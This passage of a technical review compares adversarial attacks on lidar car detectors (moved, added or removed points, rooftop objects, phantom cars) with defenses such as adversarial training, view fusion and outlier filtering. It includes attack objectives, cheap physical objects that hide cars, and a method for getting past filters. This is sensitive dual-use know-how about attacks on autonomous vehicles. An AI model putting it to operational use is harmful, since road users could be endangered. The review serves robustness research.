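| PDV | 75.9 / 36.5 | 75.2 / 58.1 | 76.5 / 60.8 | 75.9 / 58.5 | 74.3 / 76.5 | 75.4 / 76.9 |
| Part-A² | 74.9 / 48.3 | 75.4 / 58.4 | 77.4 / 54.3 | 74.9 / 71.5 | 73.6 / 74.2 | 74.4 / 73.3 |
| PointPillars | 67.2 / 43.8 | 67.2 / 45.9 | 69.4 / 50.4 | 67.2 / 55.4 | 65.7 / 59.0 | 66.4 / 60.3 |
| PV-RCNN | 71.0 / 44.9 | 75.0 / 45.7 | 75.8 / 46.4 | 71.0 / 62.5 | 72.9 / 64.6 | 73.4 / 63.5 |
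| 3DSSD | 71.5 / 41.3 | 71.5 / 40.1 | 72.5 / 41.2 | 71.5 / 59.2 | 36.0 / 36.0 | 54.7 / 53.5 |
| PointRCNN | 72.6 / 49.7 | 72.3 / 52.7 | 75.6 / 53.8 | 72.6 / 56.8 | 36.9 / 30.4 | 63.1 / 54.5 |

Both methods raised the average mAP under point-removal attacks from 45 to 51. PDV gained the most. It adjusts its confidence in a box according to the number of points inside, so it had been unusually easy to mislead by deleting points.

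Training on added points sharply reduced the accuracy of PointRCNN and 3DSSD. PointRCNN's clean mAP fell from 72.6 to 36.9, and its mAP under attack was 30.4, compared with 56.8 without any defense. BAFT recovered much of the lost clean accuracy, which suggests that an imbalance between the two losses was part of the problem. Both detectors still performed worse than their undefended versions on clean and attacked scans.

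The test with added points was also milder than it looks. The copies could move by up to a metre, but a smaller limit did more damage to six of the eight undefended detectors. PDV, for example, scored 58.5 with a limit of 1 metre and 48.3 with a limit of half a metre. A larger limit allows every position that a smaller one does, so a good attack can't get weaker as the limit grows. The search evidently missed the best positions.

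BAFT beat ordinary adversarial training on clean scans in all 24 comparisons. It is less clear how much of that gain comes from the weighting formula. Zhang, Hou and Yuan used one detector, PDV, to compare BAFT with simply adding the two losses. BAFT scored 74.3 against 73.6 on clean scans and 76.6 against 72.5 on attacked ones, but the clean difference is small and PDV's attacked scores are among the suspicious ones. Gains over normal training, such as PV-RCNN's 4.2 points on clean scans, may also partly reflect training differences unrelated to attacks, because the researchers used publicly available pretrained detectors where they could.

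Training on attacked scans helped with some natural faults. After BAFT with removed points, SECOND gained 3.1 points of mAP on scans with missing beams and 3.6 on scans where objects had lost half their points.

These attacks differ from those of a real spoofer. The spoofing lasers of 2019 and 2020 could add 164 points, but the attack here could put them anywhere around the car, regardless of where the sensor's rays go. The deletion attack removes the most sensitive 2 percent of a scan's points wherever they lie, whereas jamming can erase nearly everything in one sector, including the whole object. Since the results are all in mAP, they don't show how often an adversarially trained detector still reports a phantom car.

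### Scores that rise under attack

After ordinary adversarial training on moved points, SECOND scored 85.0 on attacked scans and 65.6 on clean ones. Zhang, Hou and Yuan present this as a gain in robustness, but a shift of zero is within the attacker's limit, so SECOND's score under the worst attack can't be higher than 65.6. The 85.0 is also higher than any detector in the study scored on clean scans, under any kind of training, so the attacked scans must have been easier than the clean ones.

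One possible reason is label leaking, in which an attack's changes to the input reveal the correct answer used to compute them. Kurakin and colleagues discovered the effect in an image classifier trained on one-step attacks computed from the true labels. It classified 88.7 percent of attacked images correctly, but only 76.6 percent of clean ones, because one-step changes are simple and predictable and it had learned to recognise them. The lidar attacks were also computed from the true boxes, so the shifts of the points on and around a car could reveal where its box belongs.

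This is an inference, and the image experiments weaken it. There, the effect vanished when the attack used several iterations, and the attack in the tests on SECOND used 40.

The reversed shifts may explain the numbers better. The attack normally moves points to raise the loss, but the reversed version moves them in the direction that, according to SECOND's own gradient, should bring its output closer to the true boxes. This harmed SECOND without adversarial training only because so many points landed in new voxels. If adversarial training made SECOND tolerant of those jumps, the test would have moved its output towards the true boxes 40 times.

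The results across detectors fit this account. When the attack moved points, only SECOND, PDV, Part-A² and, with BAFT, Voxel-RCNN scored higher on attacked scans than on clean ones. All four are voxel detectors of the kind that needed the reversal. The account is also consistent with the reversed attack raising the score of an untrained SECOND with 20-centimetre voxels, where fewer points change voxel. When the attack removed points, no detector scored higher than on clean scans. The removal attack uses only the size of each gradient, so the gradient's direction can't help the detector.

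A fairly small experiment could decide between the two explanations. It would attack the trained SECOND with reversed and with ordinary shifts, computing each kind once from the true boxes and once from the boxes SECOND itself predicts on the clean scan. If the reversal causes the excess, the excess should disappear with ordinary shifts, even when they are computed from the true boxes. If label leaking causes it, it should disappear when the attack no longer uses the true boxes. If it remained without the true boxes, label leaking would still be possible, because *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking in image classifiers even when the attack did not use the true labels.

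Whatever the cause, the experiment should include shifts computed on PointRCNN, because these harmed the undefended SECOND more than shifts computed on SECOND itself. It should also record whether each attack raises the loss. The lowest score under attack would then be the best available estimate of what training gained. Until someone runs this experiment, the voxel detectors' high scores under attack are not good evidence that adversarial training works.

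### Why two studies disagree about pillars

Zhang, Hou and Yuan found PointPillars very weak against moved points and fairly strong against added ones. Chandorkar and colleagues found the opposite in 2026. They attacked two pillar detectors, PointPillars and the newer PillarNeSt, and two voxel detectors, CenterPoint and the newer FocalFormer3D. On nuScenes, whose lidar has 32 beams, moved points cost PointPillars 10 percent of its accuracy on cars and PillarNeSt 20 percent, compared with 39 percent for FocalFormer3D and 65.5 for CenterPoint. Added points cost PointPillars 85 percent and PillarNeSt 32 percent, but neither voxel detector more than 8. *LiDAR-SHIELD*, also from 2026, sides with the earlier study:

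| Study | Dataset | PointPillars' loss, points moved | PointPillars' loss, points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Hou and Yuan | KITTI | 93% | 10% |
| *LiDAR-SHIELD* | KITTI | 89% | 12–24% |
| Chandorkar and colleagues | nuScenes, cars only | 10% | 85% |

Different datasets don't explain why the results for moved points differ, because both groups also tested on Waymo's data and each found much the same as before. On that data, PointPillars lost 9 percent of its accuracy on cars in the 2026 study, and CenterPoint lost 91 percent. In the earlier study, even a one-step attack cut PointPillars' mAP by half, while SECOND's fell by less than a fifth.

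The attacks are a more likely cause. Zhang, Hou and Yuan used an attack that increases the detector's whole loss. *LiDAR-SHIELD* uses the same method with the same number of iterations, so its agreement is a check on their measurement, not independent evidence about pillar detectors. Chandorkar and colleagues used an attack that lowers the detector's confidence, computed as the square root of the class probability times the IoU. They also chose their attacks so that every detector would face at least one suited to it, naming added points for pillar detectors and moved points for voxel detectors. Their results therefore partly reflect which attacks they chose.

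Chandorkar and colleagues suggest they got their results because a coarse grid of pillars absorbs small shifts, while an added point can spoil the features of a whole pillar. Zhang, Hou and Yuan tested whether two of the features PointPillars computes make it sensitive to attack. Besides each point's position, the network uses its offset from the average of the pillar's points and from the pillar's centre. Without either offset, PointPillars kept 64 percent of its mAP when points moved by 10 centimetres. It kept 25 percent with the offset from the average, 12 percent with the offset from the centre, and 7 percent with both. Changing the width of the pillars made no consistent difference. So the offsets make PointPillars more sensitive to PGD, but this doesn't show that they would matter under another attack.

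The same attack can also give very different results in different studies. LiDAttack, a black-box attack that searches for harmful points by trial and error, reduced the accuracy of the four detectors in the 2026 study by less than 3 percent in nearly every case. In *LiDAR-SHIELD*, a version that added 20 points around each target cut SECOND's mAP from 70.4 to 52.5.

Adversarial training that works against one attack may therefore not work against another, even if both move or add points. PointPillars improved from 4.9 to 47.2 against PGD, but a different attack damaged it most in the 2026 study. An obvious next step would be to train PointPillars on one group's attacks and test it on the other's.

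Two more results from Chandorkar and colleagues are relevant to what such training should cover. Moving points harmed the detection of nearby objects about as much as that of distant ones, so a dense cluster of points does not protect an object. For CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D on nuScenes, moving points reduced accuracy on pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists by more than 80 percent, and harmed accuracy on cars less. They recommend that future detectors train on attacked scans and take distance into account, but their main results come from attacking detectors without such training.

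### Work since then

Researchers have recently mostly measured attacks on lidar detectors rather than trained detectors to resist them. *Hi-ALPS* (2025), a robustness study of six detectors, also reviews countermeasures. Its examples of adversarial training come from work on single objects, while the defenses it describes for whole scenes rely on physical clues such as whether one object hides another. Zhang, Panse and colleagues, who built the ATLAS benchmark, tried adding a memory of earlier measurements to a detector. The memory slightly reduced missed cars but let through more phantoms in most tests, and they concluded that detectors would also need changes in training.

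A narrower approach trains the detector on altered objects instead of freely altered points. *ScAR* (2023) found that detectors are sensitive to object size. Training them on scans with objects rescaled to cause errors made them more robust to such rescaling.

The closest recent experiment concerns localization, in which a vehicle works out its position by matching lidar scans. *DisorientLiDAR* (2025) attacked a localization network by hiding regions of the scan, then retrained the network on 200 to 1,000 attacked samples. With 1,000 samples, the share of successful matches returned almost to its pre-attack level. The samples came from a pool of scans that had already been attacked, so the result gives little evidence of how the retrained network would handle a new attack designed against it.

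## Which training data make a detector accept or reject planted objects?

Zhang, Hou and Yuan trained their detectors on scans in which individual points had moved, disappeared or multiplied. An attacker can also plant a whole object, either a real one, such as cargo whose shape makes a detector miss the car underneath, or a phantom car made of false points. Training one detector on scans with random shapes on car roofs cut the share of cars an attacker could hide with cargo from 77 to 14 percent, without reducing accuracy on ordinary scans. Phantom cars are harder to train against because their points look like those of a partly hidden real car. A common way of augmenting training scans may even teach detectors to accept phantoms, though the evidence is indirect.

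### Cargo on the roof

Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, designed an object that hides a car from a lidar detector when placed on the car's roof. The attacker needs no laser and doesn't have to know the scene in advance, because the same object is meant to work on any car. To test it in simulation, they calculated where the rays of KITTI's 64-beam lidar would hit the object and added those points to the scan. They kept every original point, so the simulated object didn't block anything behind it.

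The object starts as a sphere with 162 corner points, and the attack shifts the corners. None may end up more than 0.7 metres from the centre along either horizontal axis, or 0.5 metres vertically. The attack looks for the shape that minimizes this sum:

L_adv = Σ −IoU(y\*, y) × ln(1 − s)

Here y\* is the car's true box, y is a box the detector proposes, and s is that box's confidence. The sum runs over the proposed boxes whose confidence and IoU with the true box both exceed 0.1. A box with an IoU of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9 adds 1.84 to the sum, but only 0.18 if its confidence drops to 0.2. The attack has to suppress all of these boxes, because non-maximum suppression would otherwise output the next best one. A second term keeps the surface smooth.

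The main target was PIXOR, a detector that records only whether each voxel contains a point and then looks for boxes in a bird's-eye view. This on-or-off encoding blocks gradients, so Tu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm. It scores 16 candidate shapes by how well each one hides cars, keeps the best and breeds replacements for the others.

Tu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the detector found the car before the attack, with an IoU above 0.7, but not afterwards. The optimized object hid the car from PIXOR in 77.3 percent of cases, from PointPillars in 57.5 percent and from PointRCNN in 32.3 percent. The original sphere, equally large, had little effect. They suspect that PointRCNN did better because it proposes a box from every foreground point, which leaves too many boxes to suppress on a nearby car. The attack almost never hid cars close to the sensor from PointRCNN.

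### Two ways to retrain the detector

Cars in the training scans rarely carry anything on the roof, so the simplest remedy is to add objects there. For each training scan, Tu and colleagues generated a random solid shape and put it on one car without changing the car's label. This data augmentation involves no attack. To make the shape, they drew between 50 and 200 random points, joined them into tetrahedra, removed up to 300 of the outer tetrahedra at random without splitting the shape, and used the surface of what was left.

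They also tried adversarial training. It starts from the same kind of random shape but alternates between changing the shape to hide cars better and updating the detector to find them anyway. Every 30 steps, a new random shape replaces the old one. Optimizing a shape fully before every update would have taken too much computation, so the shapes in training were much less refined than those in the test.

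After retraining PIXOR each way, Tu and colleagues optimized a new object against the retrained detector, so the test is an adaptive attack. They also attacked with six everyday objects, shifting their surfaces by up to 3 centimetres. The table shows how often each object hid the car, in percent.

| Object on the roof | Normal training, object unaltered | Normal training, object optimized | Random shapes in training | Adversarial training |
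|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free shape | – | 77.3 | 14.4 | 10.8 |
| Couch | 23.3 | 68.6 | 12.4 | 5.6 |
| Canoe | 26.9 | 59.5 | 19.6 | 18.7 |
| Table | 18.9 | 48.0 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| Cabinet | 20.7 | 54.1 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| Chair | 14.1 | 23.3 | 6.6 | 6.3 |
| Bicycle | 19.6 | 32.4 | 14.0 | 11.4 |

Average precision on the normal KITTI scans was 74.4 before retraining, 74.9 after retraining with random shapes and 74.0 after adversarial training. Differences this small could easily come from chance variation between training runs.

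Training with random shapes alone accounts for most of the improvement. In all six rows with everyday objects, PIXOR missed fewer cars with the optimized object after this training than it had missed with the ordinary, unaltered object before. Much of the original weakness therefore came from unfamiliarity with cargo. Lehner, Gasperini and colleagues found a similar weakness without any attack. In example scenes from CrashD, a dataset of rare and damaged cars, a standard PointPillars detector missed two cars and reported one that wasn't there.

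The low success rates could reflect a poor search rather than a robust detector. This is less likely because the genetic algorithm did about as well as a gradient attack on a version of PIXOR that allows gradients, although that version had not been retrained. Tu and colleagues retrained only PIXOR, and they describe the remaining success rate of 5 to 20 percent as a gap that full adversarial training might close.

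### Objects that weren't in the training data

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, object that such training protects only against attacks the defender has foreseen. Attackers can vary the number, shape, size and position of their objects, so a defender can't train on every combination. They add that such training has reduced attack success only marginally.

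The second claim goes back to *An Online Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a paper by the same group. It cites three works, including the study by Tu and colleagues, as having shown the approach to be ineffective. That misreads the Tu study, since a drop from 77.3 to 14.4 percent isn't marginal.

The first claim is more serious, and the same study partly answers it. PIXOR had trained only on random shapes, so the couch, the cabinet and the optimized objects were all new to it, but it still found most of the cars. Every object sat on the roof, however, so the position stayed the same. Size may also have mattered. The canoe was 3.5 metres long, probably longer than most of the random shapes, and it remained the most successful object under both kinds of training.

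Other attacks change where the object is placed. *Can We Use Arbitrary Objects to Attack LiDAR Perception* describes places around a car where almost any reflective object can hide it from the detector. The attack succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, and two commercial drones were enough to hide a car in a real-world test. A detector trained only on rooftop cargo has had no examples of an object hovering beside the car.

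The objects have also become easier to build. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues observed in *AE-Morpher* that a lidar misses most of the fine detail in an optimized shape. At 50 metres, beams 0.2 degrees apart land 17.5 centimetres from each other, so the points the sensor records differ from the ones the attacker planned. They rebuilt the object from flat surfaces, which a few beams can capture. Mounted on a real car, it had an average success rate of 71.4 percent as the lidar moved 12 metres. The materials, such as cardboard, cost less than 15 dollars.

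The 2025 paper contains a direct test of transfer between attacks, but the network it tests is not a detector. It is a separate network that estimates the surface of the hidden car and deletes nearby points that don't fit, before the detector runs. Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained it on two attacks and tested it on two others:

| Attacks in training | Attack in the test | Hidden cars found |
|---|---|---|
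| Objects around the car; ball on the roof | Rooftop object from Tu and colleagues | 91.7% |
| Objects around the car; ball on the roof | *AE-Morpher* | 88.3% |
| Rooftop object from Tu and colleagues; *AE-Morpher* | Objects around the car | 88.3% |
| Rooftop object from Tu and colleagues; *AE-Morpher* | Ball on the roof | 86.7% |

The ball is part of a backdoor attack, in which the attacker also tampered with the detector's training data so that it misses cars carrying the ball. When all four attacks were in the training data, the network found 88 to 95 percent of the hidden cars. The main tests used 60 scans per setting, so one scan changes the result by 1.7 percentage points, and the drop from leaving an attack out of training is barely measurable.

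They then trained the network on random clusters of points instead of real attacks, and tested it with objects placed around the car. When trained on the larger clusters, it found 90 percent of the hidden cars at 10 to 20 metres and 76.7 percent at 40 to 50 metres. When trained on the smaller ones, it found 85 and 71.6 percent. Training on all four attacks had given 93.3 and 90 percent, so random clusters were nearly as good at close range but clearly worse far away.

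Both experiments suggest that a defender can gain substantial robustness by training on random objects, without guessing the attacker's design. But the separate network only has to learn what a car's surface looks like, which is the same whatever the attacker puts nearby. A detector also has to learn to ignore the extra points. One could test whether that ability transfers by trying to hide cars from the PIXOR trained on rooftop shapes, using objects placed beside the cars.

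### Why phantom cars are harder

When a car carries cargo, its own points are still in the scan, so the correct label is still "car" and the detector only has to learn to ignore the extra points. For a phantom, the detector has to learn to report nothing where a cluster of points could belong to a real car.

Sun and colleagues tried to train two detectors, PointPillars and PointRCNN, to reject planted objects. They simulated a lidar scanning a model of a car to make 100 phantoms of 60 points each, added two to every KITTI training scan in places with nothing in front of them, and retrained the detectors on these scans. The attack's success rate fell only from 83.6 to 70.1 percent for PointPillars and from 88.3 to 79.7 percent for PointRCNN, even though the test phantoms had the same number of points as the training phantoms and came from the same simulation.

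Meanwhile, average precision fell by more than 10 percent on the cars that KITTI classes as hard, those most hidden by other objects or cut off at the edge of the view. Sun and colleagues think the small gain in robustness came from the detectors becoming worse at recognising partly hidden cars in general.

Two of their earlier experiments help explain the trade-off. They took the points of 100 partly hidden cars and moved them to an open spot 5 to 8 metres ahead, where a real car would return many more points. Three detectors still reported all of them, and the confidence changed by less than 10 percent in 99.5 percent of cases. The same happened with cars from more than 30 metres away. The detectors evidently classified each cluster without using its location or what stood in front of it. If such a detector is trained on sparse clusters labelled as cars and nearly identical ones labelled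 as nothing, it can reject more phantoms only by missing more real cars.

Sun and colleagues also attacked versions of the two detectors saved at different points during normal training. The attack succeeded more often against versions with higher average precision. Six years later, a much larger experiment found a similar pattern across different detectors.

### More accurate detectors, more phantoms

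Zhang, Panse and colleagues built the ATLAS benchmark from the validation set of Waymo's dataset, which has 195 drives of about 20 seconds each. They made twelve attacked versions of it, six with points added and six with points removed, totaling more than 460,000 sweeps. Each drive alternates between 32 clean sweeps and 32 attacked ones, or about three seconds of each.

Each phantom was a copy of the points of a labelled Waymo vehicle, rotated by up to 11 degrees and placed 15 to 20 metres ahead of the car, no more than 3 metres to either side. The phantoms had 100 to 200 points in the easy setting, 300 to 500 in the medium one and 500 to 1,000 in the hard one. In half of the versions, the phantom kept a constant distance from the car, as if the attacker were driving alongside. In the other half, it stayed at a fixed spot on the road, like a parked vehicle, and was 15 to 20 metres away in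 the last attacked sweep.

The simulated removal attack deleted points in a sector 10 to 60 degrees wide and 16 degrees high, which was aimed at a real vehicle and followed it from sweep to sweep. In some sweeps the attack failed to fire, with a probability that Zhang, Panse and colleagues took from road tests by Sato and colleagues. The success rate excludes those sweeps.

Of the nine detectors, five use a single sweep and four also use information from earlier sweeps. One of the single-sweep detectors also uses camera images. The table lists the detectors in order of mAP on clean scans. The other columns show attack success rates in percent, and the phantom rates are for the hard setting.

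| Detector | Input | Clean mAP | Phantom moving with the car | Phantom fixed on the road | Removal, 10° | Removal, 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 sweep | 65.7 | 10 | 32 | 90 | 77 |
| LoGoNet | 1 sweep and camera | 68.6 | 12 | 37 | 84 | 68 |
| PHiM | 1 sweep | 68.7 | 23 | 33 | 87 | 74 |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 sweeps | 69.1 | 29 | 45 | 75 | 59 |
| CenterFormer | 1 sweep | 69.9 | 20 | 34 | 85 | 73 |
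| DSVT | 1 sweep | 74.0 | 28 | 37 | 84 | 71 |
| MSF-8f | 8 sweeps | 74.4 | 39 | 54 | 72 | 54 |
| MSF-4f | 4 sweeps | 74.7 | 35 | 46 | 73 | 53 |
| PTT | Boxes from 32 sweeps | 74.9 | 35 | 50 | 68 | 50 |

The more accurate detectors generally lost fewer real vehicles but accepted more phantoms. CenterPoint, the least accurate, accepted 32 percent of the phantoms fixed on the road, and MSF-8f accepted 54 percent. Zhang, Panse and colleagues ranked the nine detectors by their robustness to each kind of attack and found that the two rankings were nearly reversed (R² = 0.87). A stricter confidence threshold would not solve the problem, because for most detectors and settings at least a fifth of the phantoms received a confidence above 0.7. Camera images did not help much either. LoGoNet uses them to enrich the lidar data but does not check whether the camera and lidar data are consistent.

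However, accuracy may not be the cause. The four detectors that accepted the most fixed phantoms are the four that use several sweeps. CenterPoint-4f has a lower mAP than DSVT (69.1 compared with 74.0) but accepted more of those phantoms (45 percent compared with 37). It merges four sweeps into one point cloud, so after four attacked sweeps the phantom has four times as many points. MSF and PTT start from boxes that CenterPoint-4f proposes and probably inherit some of its mistakes, so the results for the nine detectors are not independent. Among the five single-sweep detectors, more accurate ones tended to accept more of the phantoms that moved with the car, from 10 percent for CenterPoint to 28 percent for DSVT, but acceptance rates for fixed phantoms differed by only 5 percentage points.

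How ATLAS counts successes may also exaggerate the contrast. It ignores boxes with an IoU below 0.7 in both kinds of attack, so a detector that places its boxes more precisely would score worse on phantoms and better on removal, even if it were no easier to deceive. Recomputing the success rates with a lower threshold, such as 0.3, would show how much of the contrast is due to the threshold.

### Pasting cars into training scans

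Zhang, Panse and colleagues considered two explanations for the phantoms. One is that detectors with a memory carry a false object from one sweep to the next, so the error grows. The other is a training practice called ground-truth sampling.

A typical street scan contains few labelled objects, which makes training slow and leaves rare classes with hardly any examples. In ground-truth sampling, developers collect the points inside labelled boxes across the training set and paste some of these objects, with their boxes, into other scans. This improves accuracy on clean benchmarks. But a pasted car may stand where a real scan could never show one, such as behind a wall, and the scan may still contain points that the car should have hidden. Even so, the training loss is lower when the detector reports the car.

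An attacker who replays a recorded car does nearly the same thing as ground-truth sampling. The phantoms in ATLAS also consist of points copied from labelled vehicles and inserted into scans of other streets. A detector trained with ground-truth sampling has therefore seen many such objects, all labelled "car".

The ATLAS simulation hides whatever lies behind the phantom, as a real sensor would, so its phantoms break fewer physical rules than many pasted training objects do. Most of them also aren't unusually sparse, since the medium and hard ones have roughly as many points as an average KITTI car at that distance, or more. A single sweep therefore contains little evidence that such a phantom is false. Even a detector that had never trained on pasted cars would be likely to report it, and more so the better it recognised cars. This simpler explanation also fits Sun and colleagues' finding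 that phantoms succeed more often as training progresses.

### What the memory module showed

To separate the two explanations, Zhang, Panse and colleagues added a module called Latent Occupancy Tracking (LOT) to PHiM. PHiM processes a sweep sector by sector as the lidar turns. LOT works at the start of this process, before PHiM looks for boxes:

1. A small network estimates for each voxel how likely it is to be part of an object.
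2. LOT averages these scores over height, which gives a flat map of each sector.
3. A second network predicts the next sector's map from those of the preceding sectors.
4. LOT averages the prediction with the map of what the sensor actually measured, and removes voxels with low scores.

The two networks learn from maps that show where the labelled boxes are. The developers train the first, then the second, then freeze both and fine-tune the rest of PHiM.

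They compared PHiM with and without LOT after training both on a twentieth of Waymo's data, and tested them on a fifth of the attacked scans. These are the success rates in percent:

| Attack | PHiM | PHiM with LOT |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom moving with the car, easy | 6.4 | 9.9 |
| Phantom moving with the car, medium | 18.9 | 20.9 |
| Phantom moving with the car, hard | 28.2 | 27.5 |
| Phantom fixed on the road, easy | 9.2 | 12.2 |
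| Phantom fixed on the road, medium | 24.4 | 30.2 |
| Phantom fixed on the road, hard | 31.7 | 32.3 |
| Removal, 10° | 95.0 | 93.0 |
| Removal, 20° | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Removal, 30° | 98.1 | 97.8 |
| Removal, 40° | 98.3 | 97.7 |
| Removal, 50° | 86.2 | 81.9 |
| Removal, 60° | 86.8 | 82.3 |

LOT made removal slightly less successful and phantoms slightly more successful, by an average of 2.4 percentage points. Zhang, Panse and colleagues reason that errors could not have built up over time in LOT, because it predicts from other sectors of the same sweep. They take this as support for the second explanation, and in the abstract they say they traced the weakness to ground-truth sampling.

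The result does not justify such a firm conclusion. Neither the main text nor the appendix reports any detector retrained without ground-truth sampling. The appendix describes how the nine detectors work, but not which of them were trained with pasted objects. Ruling out a build-up of errors in PHiM also does not rule one out in the four detectors that do combine sweeps, which accepted the most fixed phantoms.

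Another complication is that LOT raised PHiM's mAP on clean scans from 49.0 to 54.3, a much larger change than most of those in the table. Better detectors in ATLAS tend to lose fewer real vehicles and accept more phantoms. PHiM with LOT follows the same pattern, but the results don't show why.

Some evidence suggests that detectors using several sweeps rely mostly on the newest one. When an attack began removing points from a 40-degree sector, CenterPoint-4f missed the target in about 47 percent of cases after one attacked sweep and in about 90 percent once all four of its sweeps were affected. The rate fell to about 15 percent as soon as the newest sweep was clean again, although the other three were still damaged. The detector would therefore largely accept a phantom in the newest sweep, even if earlier sweeps showed an empty road.

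Testing the explanation directly would require training the same detector with and without ground-truth sampling. Because sampling improves accuracy, the version without it would need more training data or time to reach the same clean mAP. Otherwise, it might accept fewer phantoms because it recognises fewer cars. If the two versions still accepted equally many phantoms, pasted objects would not be the cause. A third version could paste objects only where the sensor could have seen them and delete the points behind them. This would help against sparse or badly placed phantoms, but probably not against dense ones that meet the same conditions.

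### Training with the sensor's own view

Sun and colleagues had found that adding phantoms to the training data helped little, and concluded that the detectors could not learn from their usual input whether something stood in front of an object. Their proposal, Sequential View Fusion (SVF), changes the input. It projects the scan onto an image as seen from the sensor, called the front view, in which each point's column and row depend only on the angles of its ray:

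column = ⌊horizontal angle / Δθ⌋, row = ⌊vertical angle / Δφ⌋

Δθ and Δφ are the gaps between neighbouring rays, and the brackets mean rounding down. A van 10 metres away and the car it partly hides at 20 metres touch in the front view, but they are far apart in 3D, so a convolution over nearby voxels may never process them together. A sparse phantom also looks different from a real car in the front view, because its points are scattered among background points, whereas the car forms a solid patch.

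SVF first applies a segmentation network to the front view to estimate the probability that each point belongs to a vehicle. It then adds this probability to the point's data. Finally, an ordinary detector such as PointPillars or PointRCNN uses the extended points to predict boxes.

SVF uses the front view to score every point before the detector starts, and this order is important. Sun and colleagues rebuilt two older designs, MV3D and MVF, which feed the front view and another view into one network that learns how to combine them. Phantoms fooled both as often as they fooled PointPillars alone, because the networks relied mainly on the other view.

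Across attacks of up to 200 points, SVF reduced the average success rate from about 80 percent to 2.3 percent, and the rate stayed below 4.5 percent for both detectors even with the largest number of points. SVF was trained on KITTI's training scans, whereas training with added phantoms had left success rates at 70 to 80 percent. Changing the information available to the network reduced the success rate far more than adding examples did.

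Average precision fell by 0.6 to 0.7 points on cars that KITTI classes as easy, and by 1.9 to 2.8 points on moderate and hard ones. Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to the two-step training, in which the detector learns to use the segmentation network's scores on the training scans. They say the network's scores on new scans differ somewhat from those.

They also tested whether an attacker who knows about SVF could get around it. The segmentation network gave phantoms optimized against Baidu's Apollo software an average vehicle probability below 0.08, compared with about 0.73 for real vehicles. When they optimized the phantoms against the segmentation network itself, none reached 0.2. But this adaptive attack was rather weak. It could turn a phantom and move it nearer or farther away, but it couldn't rearrange the individual points. It also targeted only the segmentation score, so it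 did not search for phantoms that the final detector would report despite a low score.

SVF detects the phantoms of 2020 because they are too sparse for their distance or look half hidden although nothing stands in front of them. As with *Shadow-Catcher*, these clues disappear once an attacker can match the lidar's density, so the tests with 200 points are weak evidence of how SVF would handle later attacks like *PLA-LiDAR*. ATLAS doesn't include SVF among its nine detectors. *Exorcising “Wraith”* (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2023) similarly argues that earlier defenses against phantom cars target specific attacks or depend on rules fixed in advance. SVF learns its rule from data, but that rule still depends on the limits of the attacker's equipment.

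## Can filtering or transforming the scan stop an attack?

Sequential View Fusion requires retraining the detector. Other defenses leave the detector unchanged and alter the scan before detection, for instance by deleting isolated points or rotating the whole scan. Some of these changes work well against an attacker who doesn't expect them. Rotation raised the share of clean mAP that PointPillars kept under attack from 7.3 to 59.5 percent, but when the attack took the rotation into account, the share was 7.7 percent. On a street, filters that delete isolated points may also remove a distant pedestrian and keep a phantom car, because the phantom's points can be closer together.

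### Deleting isolated points

The most common filter, statistical outlier removal, assumes that false points lie unusually far from their neighbours. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *DUP-Net*, applied it to classifiers of single objects:

1. For each point, compute d, the average distance to its k nearest neighbours.
2. Compute the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of d over all points.
3. Delete every point whose d is μ + ασ or more.

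They set k to 2 and α to 1.1, and *Beyond Defenses* (2026) still tests classifiers with the same values.

For example, six points might lie on a line at 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100 centimetres. Their average distances to their two nearest neighbours are 15, 10, 10, 10, 15 and 65 centimetres. The mean is 20.8 and the standard deviation 19.9, so the threshold is 20.8 + 1.1 × 19.9 = 42.7 centimetres. The filter deletes the point at 100 and keeps the rest.

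Now suppose the point at 100 is false and the attacker adds two more, at 101 and 102. The three false points have average distances of 1 to 1.5 centimetres. The mean falls to 8 and the standard deviation to 5.5, which lowers the threshold to 14.1 centimetres. The filter keeps all three false points and deletes the real ones at 0 and 40.

### How attackers broke DUP-Net

After filtering, DUP-Net uses PU-Net, a network trained to fill in surfaces, to expand the remaining points to 2,048. This is meant to restore the parts of the object that the attacker or the filter removed. Zhou and colleagues tested this on ModelNet40, a dataset of computer-designed objects in 40 classes, with 1,024 points per object. The classifier was PointNet, which works on raw points. The table shows PointNet's accuracy in percent against attackers who didn't know about the defense. Random sampling here means deleting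 500 points at random.

| Attack | No defense | Random sampling | Outlier removal | DUP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3 | 83.0 | 86.5 | 86.3 |
| Points moved | 0.7 | 64.7 | 81.4 | 84.5 |
| Individual points added | 12.7 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 62.7 |
| Three clusters added | 0.7 | 92.0 | – | 87.6 |
| Three small objects added | 2.7 | 92.4 | – | 68.4 |
| 200 points removed | 39.1 | 35.1 | 36.8 | 43.7 |

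Outlier removal did best against moved points, many of which ended up off the object's surface. When the attacker added small objects, DUP-Net did much worse than random sampling, probably because the points of a compact object are close together and so don't look like outliers. When the attacker removed points, the filter made the results slightly worse by removing more. Three of the accuracies against added clusters and objects are higher than the same defense achieved on clean objects, so those tests presumably used an easier selection.

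DUP-Net could also reduce accuracy. Shifts computed on PointNet had little effect on another classifier, DGCNN, which still labelled 91.2 percent of the objects correctly. Placing DUP-Net in front of DGCNN lowered that to 40.7 percent.

Zhou and colleagues expected the filter to be hard to attack because it blocks gradients. It either keeps a point or deletes it, and a tiny shift usually doesn't change that decision, so the gradient doesn't show an attacker how to get past the filter. *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* describes a simple way around this. At each step, the attacker runs the filter, notes which points survive and treats that list as fixed, then computes gradients through PU-Net and the classifier and shifts the points accordingly. These gradients are approximate because they ignore that a shift may change which points survive,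 but the attack still reduced DUP-Net's accuracy from 84.5 percent to zero. It needed larger changes, with an average total size of 1.62 instead of 0.77 on objects scaled to run from −1 to 1.

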